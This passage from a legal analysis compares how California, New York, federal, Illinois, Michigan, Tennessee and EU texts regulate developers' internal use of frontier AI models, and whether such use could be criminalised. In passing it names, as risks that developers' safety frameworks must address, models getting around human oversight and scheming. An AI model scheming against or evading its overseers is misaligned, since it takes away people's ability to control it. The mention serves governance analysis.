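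The ban did not specify a mental state. A developer broke it whenever an unreasonable risk existed, even if no one there had noticed, whereas auditors were liable for certain breaches only if they acted intentionally or recklessly. A civil court can apply the ban because both sides can call experts and argue about what was reasonable. If a legislature copied the ban's wording unchanged into a criminal code, it would create strict liability for misjudging a probability.

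Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. The ban on internal use was not among his stated reasons, so the veto is weak evidence of whether such a ban could pass on its own.

### New York's first three versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through three versions in the first half of 2025. All three barred large developers from deploying a model where that would unreasonably risk critical harm. They defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model or to make a frontier model foreseeably available" to third parties, so the ban covered internal use, although only the definition made this clear.

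The exception widened as the bill was revised. The first version, from the New York State Assembly, exempted use only "as reasonably necessary for" training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, or complying with the law. The second, from the New York State Senate, dropped the words about necessity, so a developer no longer had to show that it needed to run the model in order to train or test it. The third version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the wider exception and passed in June.

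The June text also narrowed the definition of critical harm, which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The two earlier versions counted harm that a developer caused by creating, using, storing or releasing a model, but the June text dropped "creating". It also covered only models that acted with no meaningful human intervention, whereas the earlier versions covered models that acted with "limited" human intervention. If an employee checked on an agent once a day, its actions might have fallen outside the new wording, depending on what a court thought "meaningful" required.

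The June text was better suited to internal use than SB 1047 on two points. It required developers to keep their test records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, and "deployed" included internal use, so the period also made sense for a model that was never released. A company that bought all the rights to a frontier model also took over the seller's duties, so a developer could not have freed a model from the law by selling it to another company for private use.

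The first version allowed a penalty of up to 5% of the total computing cost of training the developer's frontier models for a first violation, and up to 15% for later ones. The second version replaced these percentages with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million, which the third version kept. For a company that had spent $2 billion on computing for training, the limit for a first violation would have fallen from $100 million to $10 million. In every version, the attorney general would have had to bring a civil action and could also have asked for an injunction.

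Published summaries often missed how far the ban went. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* described a prohibition on "releasing" a model that the developer itself determined to be too risky. The bill used the word "deploy", which it defined to include use, and the risk did not depend on the developer's own determination. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN 57 The RAISE Act* was more accurate in saying that developers would have to hold back unreasonably risky models, but a reader could easily take that to mean only withholding them from the public. If specialists overlooked the word "use" in a definition, an engineer might too. A drafter who wants to ban internal use, especially with a criminal penalty, should put the word "use" in the ban itself, as California did.

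### What New York enacted

The Senate passed the June text on June 12, 2025, by 58 votes to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 as chapter 699 of that year's laws. But Hochul signed only after legislators agreed to amend the act. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), she regularly agrees not to veto a bill if the legislature immediately changes it as she asks.

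The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced on January 8 as S 8828, repealed the whole RAISE article and replaced it with a new one. The Assembly's identical bill, A 9449, is sometimes cited as the amending bill, but Hochul signed the Senate bill, on March 27, 2026. The new article takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no version of the RAISE Act binds any developer in December 2026.

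New York formally had a ban on dangerous internal use for eight days in March 2026. The June text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which Alston & Bird, a law firm, gave as March 19. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records that the amending bill reached Hochul only on March 20, and her signature a week later moved the start date to 2027. Nobody is known to have enforced the ban in the meantime. Had it been a criminal ban, anyone who broke it during those eight days could have remained liable, because the general rule in New York is that repealing a statute does not cancel liability for offences committed while it was in force.

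News reports from the week of the signing add to the confusion. Andrews, for example, wrote in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the law covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue and starts in 2027. Both statements were true of the agreed amendments but not of the text Hochul had just signed. Anyone who cites "the RAISE Act" for the meaning of "deploy" should specify the version.

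In her memorandum on signing the bill, Hochul objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This objection may explain why the ban on "unreasonable risk" was removed, since the bill supplied no test for such risk, but the quoted passage does not mention the ban.

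According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul opened negotiations with a complete rewrite that copied California's newer law, SB 53, almost word for word. SB 53 has no ban on risky use, so legislators would have had to bargain to get theirs back. The talks stalled for a time, and Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer. Andrews reports that the technology industry had pressed for changes while the sponsors wanted stronger protections.

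The sponsors won some additions to the California text. Comparing the two laws suggests that these included a new oversight office that can make rules and a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents (California allows 15 days). The sponsors did not get the ban back, most likely because it was dropped with the rest of the June text once California's law became the starting point. No published account shows that Hochul or the industry objected specifically to covering internal use.

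### What California and New York require now

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. New York adopted this definition in its amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both laws exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so giving an unreleased model to an outside testing firm such as Irregular would not count as deploying it.

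Both laws still regulate internal use through the safety framework, which each large developer must write, publish and follow. A developer is large if its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries about internal use, normally every three months.

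Both laws impose duties to assess, document and report, but neither forbids a company to run a model that its own assessment shows to be dangerous. Kwon and Casper pointed out that neither law defines "extensively". Hochul's complaint about specificity could apply equally to that word. Thirty thousand agents on an internal platform would surely qualify, while a pilot with nine agents might not.

The laws do contain an indirect prohibition, because a company that fails to follow its own framework can be fined. Suppose a framework commits the company to test for scheming before any extensive internal use, and a manager skips the test. That is a violation in both states, even if nothing goes wrong. But if the framework had required only a meeting of senior staff, the company could hold the meeting and start using the model. The company therefore writes much of the rule it has to follow, and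 attaching a criminal penalty to this clause would give every developer a strong reason to promise less.

Another provision of New York's amended law, which has received little commentary, in effect makes registration a condition of internal use. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the oversight office's costs. The law does not define "operate", but in ordinary speech a company that runs a model for its own staff is operating it. "Deploy" already covers third parties, so "operate" should add something.

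The condition is unrelated to danger, though. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and doesn't have to describe the model. The penalty is also light. The New York State Assembly's copy of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets it at $1,000 for each day without a statement ($365,000 a year), plus any unpaid fees, after notice and a hearing.

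The penalty clause also relies on an undefined term, which can matter less in a civil law than in a criminal one. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" in New York, but the law defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", not "large frontier model". A regulator can treat this as an obvious mistake, whereas a defendant facing prison would argue that the legislature had created an offence about something that does not exist.

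Compared with the June text, the enacted law is weaker in other ways that matter for internal use:

- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the June figures. It applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Running a dangerous model is not on the list.
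- The section on penalties no longer mentions injunctions. Under the June text, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a company from using a model. Under the new text, that power would have to come from some other law.
- The clause about buyers has gone. A frontier developer is now a person who trained a model or began to train it, and Davis Wright Tremaine reads this to exclude companies that only use, license or host models developed by others. A company that bought a model outright and ran it privately might therefore owe nothing.

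The law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so a model that no customer can reach still falls under it if the company runs it there. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law more narrowly, as applying to developers who make their models available in the state.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that Hochul signed the June text about a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a challenge. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so both laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

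### Congress, Illinois and Michigan

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for advanced AI systems. It would bar developers from deploying a system unless they took part in the programme and supplied the information the department asked for. The bill's definition of "deploy" covers releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban does not cover work that stays inside the company. The department might still learn about that work, because developers would have to take part and supply information whether or not they had released anything.

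"Custody" is a less precise test than "third party". A customer who uses a model over the internet never takes custody of it, since the model stays on servers the developer controls. The senators surely meant to cover such customers, and the words about giving access support that reading, but a defence lawyer could argue that the system never left the developer's custody. Conversely, a developer that runs a model for its own staff in another company's data centre has arguably let it out of its custody without letting any outsider use it. Contracts would settle most such cases, though a clearer definition would remove the need to rely on them.

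The bill sets a penalty of at least $1 million a day and no prison term. It has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, also begins its definition of "deploy" with making a model available to a third party, and it mentions internal use separately where it grants the power to issue emergency orders.

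Illinois's SB 315, approved by June 2026, follows the California approach, and none of the duties that CSIS and Newsroom America report amounts to a ban on using a model internally. But its similarity to the other laws doesn't settle the details. Two New York acts with the same title treat internal use in opposite ways, so anyone advising a developer in Illinois should start with the definition of "deploy" in the final text.

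Michigan's HB 4668 was introduced in June 2025, in the same months as the early RAISE versions. It would require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol and to have outside auditors check their compliance, with civil fines for breaches. The bill as introduced has no separate ban on running a dangerous model. It has not become law, and Michigan's two-year session ends at the end of 2026.

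### The texts side by side

| Text | Operative verb or duty | Exception | Internal use | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Not to "use" a model or make it available if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Purposes exclusively related to training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance | Prohibited above that level of risk; otherwise reported | Civil penalty up to 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost; injunction; damages | Vetoed September 2024 |
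| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Not to "deploy", which includes "use", if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Training, developing, evaluating, legal compliance | Prohibited above that level of risk | Civil penalty up to $10 million, then $30 million; injunction | Signed December 2025; replaced March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | To review risks before deploying or using "extensively internally"; not to "operate" without a disclosure statement | Outside access mainly for development or evaluation is not deployment | Reported; allowed once the developer has registered | Civil penalty up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
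| California SB 53 | To review risks before deploying or using "extensively internally" | As in New York's amended act | Reported | Civil penalty up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not to "deploy" without joining a federal testing programme | Whatever stays in the developer's custody | Outside the ban; information on request | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025 |
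| Illinois SB 315 | To publish a framework, assess and reduce risks, and report critical incidents | None reported | No ban reported | Civil duties; no offence reported | Approved by June 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | To write, publish and follow a safety protocol | Not applicable, as there is no ban | Left to the company's protocol | Civil fines | Introduced June 2025 |

The sanctions run from $1,000 a day to a share of the cost of training, and none includes prison. Where a text names an enforcer, it is usually an attorney general bringing a civil action. Mental-state words are rare and mostly concern false statements. The June RAISE text, for instance, prohibited "knowingly" making false statements in safety documents, but its ban on deployment had no such word. The drafters were evidently willing to hold a company responsible for an unreasonable risk it had failed to see, which is much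 easier to justify when the only consequence is a payment or an order to stop.

### Tennessee's proposed felony

Tennessee's SB 1493 was filed in December 2025 for the 2026 session. As introduced, it would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide or homicide, form an emotional relationship with a user, or simulate a human being, among other things. Class A is the state's most serious felony class below first-degree murder and carries 15 to 60 years in prison.

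The introduced bill differs from the frontier-model texts in almost every element. Its verb is "train", so the crime could be complete before anyone, inside or outside the company, had used the system. It explicitly specifies a mental state. It applies to AI of any size and depends on what the developer trains the system to do, whereas SB 1047 and the June RAISE text depended on the computing power used to train a model and the scale of the harm it might cause. A small company that knowingly trained a chatbot to be an affectionate companion might therefore commit an offence under the bill, but a developer would not commit one by using a very large and dangerous model for its own research.

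Press reports that Tennessee was making AI training a felony relied on this introduced wording. It is good evidence that a legislator was prepared to propose prison for something a developer does in private, but not of what the legislature accepted. New York's experience with "deploy" shows the risk of citing an early version as law, and the authoritative wording for Tennessee is whatever appears in its session laws. Even the introduced version would be a precedent only for punishing what a company deliberately trains a system to do. It offers no wording for internal use, where the usual worry is that the model will do something its developer never intended.

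## What "putting into service" covers in EU law

European product law has long covered equipment that its maker never sells. The rules apply once the maker "puts it into service", which roughly means starting to use it. The EU AI Act uses the same phrase and defines it to include a company's own use. On its face, then, the Act can apply without a release, unlike most US texts. It is less certain that this holds for a frontier model, because the Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them.

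### A phrase from the factory floor

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 counts a company that builds a machine for its own use as a manufacturer. It defines putting a machine into service as its first use in the Union for its intended purpose. A car-parts maker that builds a press for its own production line must therefore meet the directive's safety requirements, compile a technical file and attach the CE mark before the press starts work, even if the company never sells it.

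Placing a product on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of business, which normally requires a supplier and a recipient. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, cites the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. According to the handbook, putting into service takes place when the end user first uses the product in the Union, and this concept extends the rules beyond the moment of supply.

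Unlike a factory press, a frontier model has more than one use, and its developer starts running it before it is finished. Much of the difficulty below comes from these two differences.

### Article 3(11) and "own use"

Under the Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use directly to a deployer, or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A deployer here is anyone who uses an AI system professionally under their own authority, which is almost the opposite of what "deploy" means in the US laws that use it only for giving outsiders access.

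The word "supply" is an odd fit when a company uses a system it built itself. Pistillo reads it as "making available", which matches its use in several other EU product laws. The Act's definition of a provider covers both a company that develops a system and one that has it developed, and Article 3 doesn't distinguish between them for own use. This counts against a possible objection from developers that "own use" was meant for cases where a company hires a contractor to build its system and the contractor supplies it. The machinery precedent also supports Pistillo's reading.

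The "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An internal tool may have little of this material. Pistillo argues that if a provider means to use a system internally, that is its intended purpose. A regulator would probably agree, since otherwise a company could avoid the Act by writing nothing down. The phrase "in the Union" is harder to interpret, and Pistillo leaves open how courts will apply it when the servers are in Texas and some of the users are in Paris.

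### Four routes to covering internal use

Article 2(1) lists who is subject to the Act, and Pistillo finds four ways to read it as covering internal use. He works at Apollo Research, which published Stix and colleagues' case for governing internal use, so he is not neutral, but he sets out the weaknesses of his arguments.

The EU AI Act applies to internal use most directly through its clause on providers that put AI systems into service in the Union, wherever those providers are based. Because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use, the clause would apply when a US company first gave an internal coding agent to its staff in Paris.

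Another argument relies on the words "placing on the market". The Act defines this as a first supply for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, with or without payment. Pistillo points out that the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation defines "in the course of a commercial activity" to include use in a trader's own business. By analogy, a developer that ran a system for its own business would be placing it on the market. Pistillo has doubts about this argument because it strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves "putting into service" covering very little that "placing on the market" does not. The definition of "putting into service" also refers to use "in the Union" rather than "on the Union market", and a court would probably assume that the difference was deliberate.

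The clause on deployers avoids both problems. It applies to anyone established or located in the Union who uses an AI system under their authority, wherever the developer built it. French engineers using their American employer's internal agent could bring the company within this clause for as long as they kept using it, and no one would need to identify a first use.

The Act's widest route covers providers and deployers outside the Union if someone uses their system's output inside it. If a model in California designs an experiment and the company's Dublin office runs it, the Act might apply to the system even though nobody in Europe can access it. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing from September, calls this clause difficult. EU legislators included it partly to stop companies sending European data abroad for processing and bringing the results back, but its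 wording covers much more than that. In guidelines on a different part of the Act, the Commission has written that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use downstream should not trigger obligations by itself, but a developer that routinely sends its model's research to Dublin could hardly call that use incidental.

A later change to the Act gives some support to Pistillo's general reading. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, kept the definition of putting into service and both research exclusions, but it gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. That responsibility covers a system's deployers only if they are also its provider or belong to the same group, so legislators had in mind companies that use their own systems. The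 support is modest because the clause also fits a company whose staff use a product it already sells.

### The two research exclusions

Articles 2(8) and 2(6) are easy to confuse. Article 2(8) is about work done on a system or model, and excludes research, testing and development before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) is about work done with a system or model, and excludes one that a company "specifically developed" and began using for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

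Pistillo argues that the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only the time before any deployment, internal or external, so it creates no exception for internal use. The exclusion still applies when an engineer measures how well an unfinished model writes code. It ends when the company starts relying on that code, because the company has then put the system into service. Pistillo leaves open whether the exclusion covers only planning and experiments or also the main training run and the refinement afterwards.

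On this reading, the exclusion in Article 2(8) would probably have covered OpenAI's July tests of its research prototype. The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment in order to gather data, and OpenAI believed its agents were inside such an environment.

Article 2(6) matters most for automated AI research. Pistillo thinks a developer would usually fail if it argued that a model that designs experiments all day exists only for research. The word "sole" rules out a model that also does other jobs, and "specifically developed" rules out a general model that the company later assigned to research. *Recital 25*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the Act, also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, to which the Act applies once a company puts the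 resulting system into service.

The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, and has a separate category for research aimed at developing products and processes. Pistillo draws two tests from this, scale and purpose. Under these tests, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific, while using a system to improve the company's training methods or use its chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

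The analogy is helpful but not conclusive. Pistillo concedes that the Large Hadron Collider is plainly science, yet it is far beyond laboratory scale. The EU's data protection regulation also weakens the analogy, because under its recitals scientific research should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. A developer would cite that regulation instead of REACH, and the AI Act has no rule on which a court should prefer. Purpose can also change over time. A company might publish a new learning method as pure science and build its next commercial model on it months later.

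The phrase "AI systems or AI models" is also open to dispute. A developer could build a research-only system around a general model and claim that the system is exempt even if the model isn't. Pistillo treats this as an open question.

### Systems, models and Recital 97

Even if the Act covers an internal AI system, the company may have few duties, because they depend on what the system is used for. The European Commission says in its online answers about the Act that systems outside the prohibited, high-risk and transparency categories have no specific obligations, and cites an early estimate that these would make up 85% of all systems. The high-risk list includes certain uses in employment and law enforcement, but not writing code or running machine-learning experiments. A developer could therefore accept all four of Pistillo's routes and still have almost no duties for the internal use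 that worries most writers.

The duties suited to frontier AI apply to models. A provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the large-scale dangers the model poses. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold for a frontier model. But Article 2(1)(a) covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place them on the market, while it covers providers of AI systems also when they put them into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Read literally, these provisions would exempt a developer from the model duties for as long as it used the model only internally.

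Recital 97 may close this gap. Courts use recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, to interpret its articles. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Staff can't do much with a model until someone gives it tools, permissions and an interface, and those additions make it a system. The Commission likewise regards agents as AI systems that typically contain a general-purpose model. So the first internal use of an agent would count as placing its model on the market, and only a model that nobody had connected to anything would stay outside the Act.

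Under the recital, the model duties don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". If "always" overrides the exception, frontier developers can't use it.

The Commission has not been consistent about this. The European Commission's *QA Commissione UE General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits the exception to models without systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are more cautious. Their examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include a model's use in internal processes only if those processes are essential to a product or service for third parties or affect people's rights in the Union. The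 Commission's online answers use similar wording but add "at least", which leaves room for other cases. The guidelines are not legally binding. *EU Commission* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, noted that the Commission had promised to explain what providers must do during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

The disagreement may not matter for the most heavily used models. A company whose model writes nine-tenths of its code will struggle to argue that the model isn't essential to its products. That argument would be stronger for a model that only runs safety experiments, or only works on a successor the company may never sell.

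The Commission also treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model. An unreleased variant of a model already on sale, such as a helpful-only version for staff, is therefore on the market too. This removes much of the difficulty of proving which version a company ran on a given day. Uncertainty remains mainly about models from a new pre-training run from which the company has released nothing.

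Once the Act covers a model, its provider must manage systemic risk throughout the model's life, including before release. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show compliance. Under the code, signatories should continue to develop, supply or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This condition is the nearest European counterpart to California's vetoed ban on risky use, but it is weaker because each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

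Pistillo's treatment of Recital 109 weakens the argument from Recital 97. Recital 109 would exempt people who merely use a model for scientific research, which is wider than the exemption in Article 2(6), and Pistillo rejects it because a recital can't override an article. A developer could raise the same objection to Recital 97, since Article 2(1)(a) covers models only when they are placed on the market, and nobody would ordinarily describe private use that way. The best reply is that Recital 97 contradicts no article and only explains what placing a model on the market means. Pistillo adds that excluding internal models would be strange, because the Act would then cover weaker AI inside these companies but not the strongest.

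Kwon and Casper accept this reading but say important boundaries are untested. They rely on Pistillo's memorandum, so their agreement is not independent support. They also argue that for models used only internally, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes, because the code's detailed reports are due when a company places a model on the market. That is hard to reconcile with Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

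Pistillo's argument is probably strong enough for a regulator to ask a frontier developer about its internal models, but it would be a poor basis for a conviction. The prosecutor would have to show that the defendant should have known, from a recital, that using a tool internally amounted to putting its model on the market.

### Penalties, and Italy's Law 132/2025

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For smaller companies that breach the rules on systems, the maximum is the lower of the two.

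| Breach | Maximum fine | Possible internal example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | Reading employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Most other duties for AI systems | €15 million or 3% | Using a high-risk recruitment tool without the required checks, once those rules apply |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3%, if the breach was intentional or negligent | Failing to assess a systemic-risk model that the Act covers |
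| Misleading information to authorities about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | Hiding a system's real use from an inspector |

For a developer with €40 billion in turnover, 3% is €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times New York's maximum for a first violation. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company obey a decision or allow an inspection. For the same developer, the maximum would be about €5.5 million a day.

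All these fines are administrative, and nobody can go to prison under the AI Act itself. But Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties for infringements, and according to a recital in the July 2026 regulation, these penalties may be criminal. That recital concerns two new prohibitions, on AI-made sexual images of children and of people who have not consented, but Article 99(1) is general, so a member state could probably make some other breaches a crime too.

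A member state might have trouble enforcing such a crime against a frontier developer. The AI Office has exclusive power to supervise and enforce the Act for most systems built on a developer's own model, and an internal research agent is normally one of these. A defendant would argue that a national prosecutor had no authority to enforce the same duties, and no court is known to have ruled on the point. Inspectors from the AI Office can enter premises in the Union, copy records and question staff, but they may use what they collect only for the purposes of the Act, so a prosecutor relying on a separate national offence might also have to gather the evidence again.

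Italy has taken the idea of a national offence furthest. Its Law 132, which took effect on October 10, 2025, gave the government twelve months to adopt decrees on the unlawful use of AI. Under Article 24, the government must create separate offences for failing, intentionally or negligently, to adopt or update safety measures in the production, circulation or "professional use" of AI systems. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security. The government must also specify when individuals are criminally responsible, taking account of how much control they actually had over the system.

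"Professional use" would naturally include a developer running its own model for its own work, so such an offence could cover internal use even if the model were never released. It would punish a failure to adopt safeguards that results in danger, while leaving careful use lawful. A decree would still have to specify the required safety measures. The AI Act doesn't list any for an internal research agent outside the high-risk category, and if Italy wrote its own list, companies might argue that it conflicted with the Act's uniform rules.

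Law 132 directly created some crimes, including spreading deceptive AI-made images, video or voices of a person without their consent and causing them unjust harm, which carries one to five years in prison. But the offence for missing safety measures first needs a decree, and the twelve months for adopting one ended in October 2026. Before citing Italy as a country where this offence already exists, a reader would need to find the decree in the Italian official gazette.

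### Borrowing the phrase in a US statute

A US law that used "putting into service" as its trigger would explicitly cover a developer's own use of a model, even if the developer never sold it. The drafter would not have to stretch the meaning of "deploy" to cover a company's own engineers. The phrase also provides a workable dividing line, since testing is exempt until the model enters service and real work after that point is covered.

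"Putting into service" refers to a first use, and internal AI may not have a recognisable one. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can pass gradually from experiment to everyday reliance without a single moment of deployment. For example, an engineer might try it on a real bug in March, a team might adopt it in April, and the company might depend on it by June. A prosecutor would have to prove at least that the first use came after the law took effect and within the limitation period.

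The focus on first use could also leave out most of the people involved. In the EU, putting a system into service brings continuing duties, so it matters little that the event itself is over in a day. But if a US statute made it a crime to put a model into service without a permit, the offence might be complete on the first day. A manager who kept the model running for the next year might argue that someone else had already put it into service. EU legislators avoided this problem in their July 2026 bans on AI-made sexual images by listing "use" as a separate prohibited act. The ban on use covers only deployers who use a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output is not a breach.

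The drafter would also inherit the Act's uncertainty about what counts as a system. Slaughter and May observe that a company could define a system as a single function or as everything connected to it, and that Commission guidance doesn't settle the question. Under draft guidelines, several AI systems that form a larger one count as a single system for high-risk classification, but it is unclear whether this applies more widely. This uncertainty would make it even harder to count offences when thousands of agents share one platform. A US text could avoid this problem, and the gap that Recital 97 has to fill, by naming the model itself, whether the company runs it alone or as part of a larger system.

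The EU can tolerate loose wording because its regulator can settle doubts before it punishes anyone. The AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before it finds a breach, and it can accept binding commitments and close the case. A US criminal court has no similar procedure and would not be bound by the Blue Guide or the Commission's answers to questions. It would start from ordinary English, in which people rarely "supply" something to themselves, and the rule of lenity would then favour the defendant. A drafter can keep the useful part of the EU text by prohibiting specified uses of a model, "including the developer's own use", and leaving out "supply", "first use" and "intended purpose".

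## Separating research and testing from use

Any law on internal use needs an exception for safety testing, because nobody can find out what a model will do without running it. But an exception for research in general would exempt the law's main target, automated AI research, because a company with thousands of agents working on its next model can truthfully describe all of their work as research.

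Kwon and Casper warn that a strict line between testing and use burdens legitimate research and may discourage useful experiments, while a loose one leaves a loophole. A regulator can tolerate some overlap between the two, but a criminal court has to decide whether a particular run of the model was inside the exception.

### One invented model in five stages

The company, model and dates in this example are invented. A large Californian developer with offices in New York and Paris finishes training a model on 1 March, after using more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing. Fifty evaluators test it for 14 days. On 15 March the company opens it to 3,000 employees, who use it for coding. On 1 June, 20,000 agent instances (copies of the model working in parallel) begin running experiments on its successor. On 1 September, engineers from an outside contractor join a pilot in which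 they use the same coding agent on the developer's software.

The table treats all four texts as if they were in force, and follows Pistillo's reading of the EU Act.

| Stage | SB 1047 | RAISE, June 2025 text | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends | Exempt as training | Exempt as training | No new duty | Excluded as development |
| 50 evaluators, 14 days | Exempt if the evaluation is reasonable and has no other purpose | Exempt as evaluation | Almost certainly not "extensive" use | Excluded as testing |
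| 3,000 employees coding | Covered; banned if the risk is unreasonable | Covered; banned if the risk is unreasonable | Probably "extensive"; risk review first | In service once the Paris staff have it |
| 20,000 agents on the successor | Covered, unless the successor counts as the same model | Covered, except when evaluating a frontier model | "Extensive"; risk review first | Probably covered as product-oriented research |
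| Contractor joins a pilot | Covered, as use or as commercial availability | Covered, as use or as third-party access | Possibly deployment, which requires a public report | Already covered |

All four texts leave the evaluators alone and cover the coders in some way. They differ most over the agents.

The exception in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was limited to work on the model the company was running, so it would not normally cover experiments on a successor. It might cover them if the successor were the same model with more training. Under the bill, extra training produced a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A company that improved its model in smaller rounds could argue that it was still training the model it was using.

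The New York State Senate's exception included evaluating "other frontier models". That makes sense for a developer that uses one model to grade another's answers, but it has an odd effect on the 20,000 agents. The exception applies when they test a full-size successor, which is a frontier model, but not when they train a small model to try out an idea, because the small model is below the threshold. The drafters can hardly have intended to be stricter about the small experiment. Measuring results is also a large part of AI research, so a company could claim the exception for all the measuring its agents did on large models.

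The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no research exception for internal use. It doesn't need one because a company may use a model internally once it has reviewed the risks. If that use were punishable by prison, developers would insist on an exception, and much of the argument in court would be about its wording.

### Purpose, permissions, scale and time

A drafter can separate research and testing from use according to why the company is running the model, what the company lets it do, at what scale it runs, or how long ago training ended. Kwon and Casper compare functional criteria, such as whether the company relies on the model's work, with mechanical ones, such as a cap on computing. They think functional criteria fit the risk better but depend on what companies report about themselves. Mechanical criteria are easier to check but may cover too much or too little.

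SB 1047 and the EU exclusions rely on purpose, which is close to the ordinary meaning of research but easy to fake. The invented company could record every coding session, score the results and describe its 3,000 employees as participants in a long evaluation. The word "reasonable" would rule out the most blatant versions, but others would be harder to exclude because a realistic test of a coding model involves staff doing real work. Strict wording, such as "exclusively", can instead exclude genuine testing. An evaluator who passed on the model's repair of a real security flaw would have a second purpose and might lose the exception.

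A more workable version of the purpose test classifies a run by what happens to its output. The run counts as a test if the company uses the output only to judge the model, and as use if someone adds code the model wrote to the company's software. The company's software records would usually show which happened. This version works less well for research, where the output is often an idea. A researcher who has read the agents' results can't unlearn them, and can write up the best one as their own.

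Uncertainty about purpose harms safety research most. Anthropic's 14-day pledge, which Häggström quotes, does not restrict safety work, but many projects improve both safety and capabilities. For example, teaching a model to reliably follow long instructions makes it safer and more useful. A prosecutor would therefore need expert evidence about each project.

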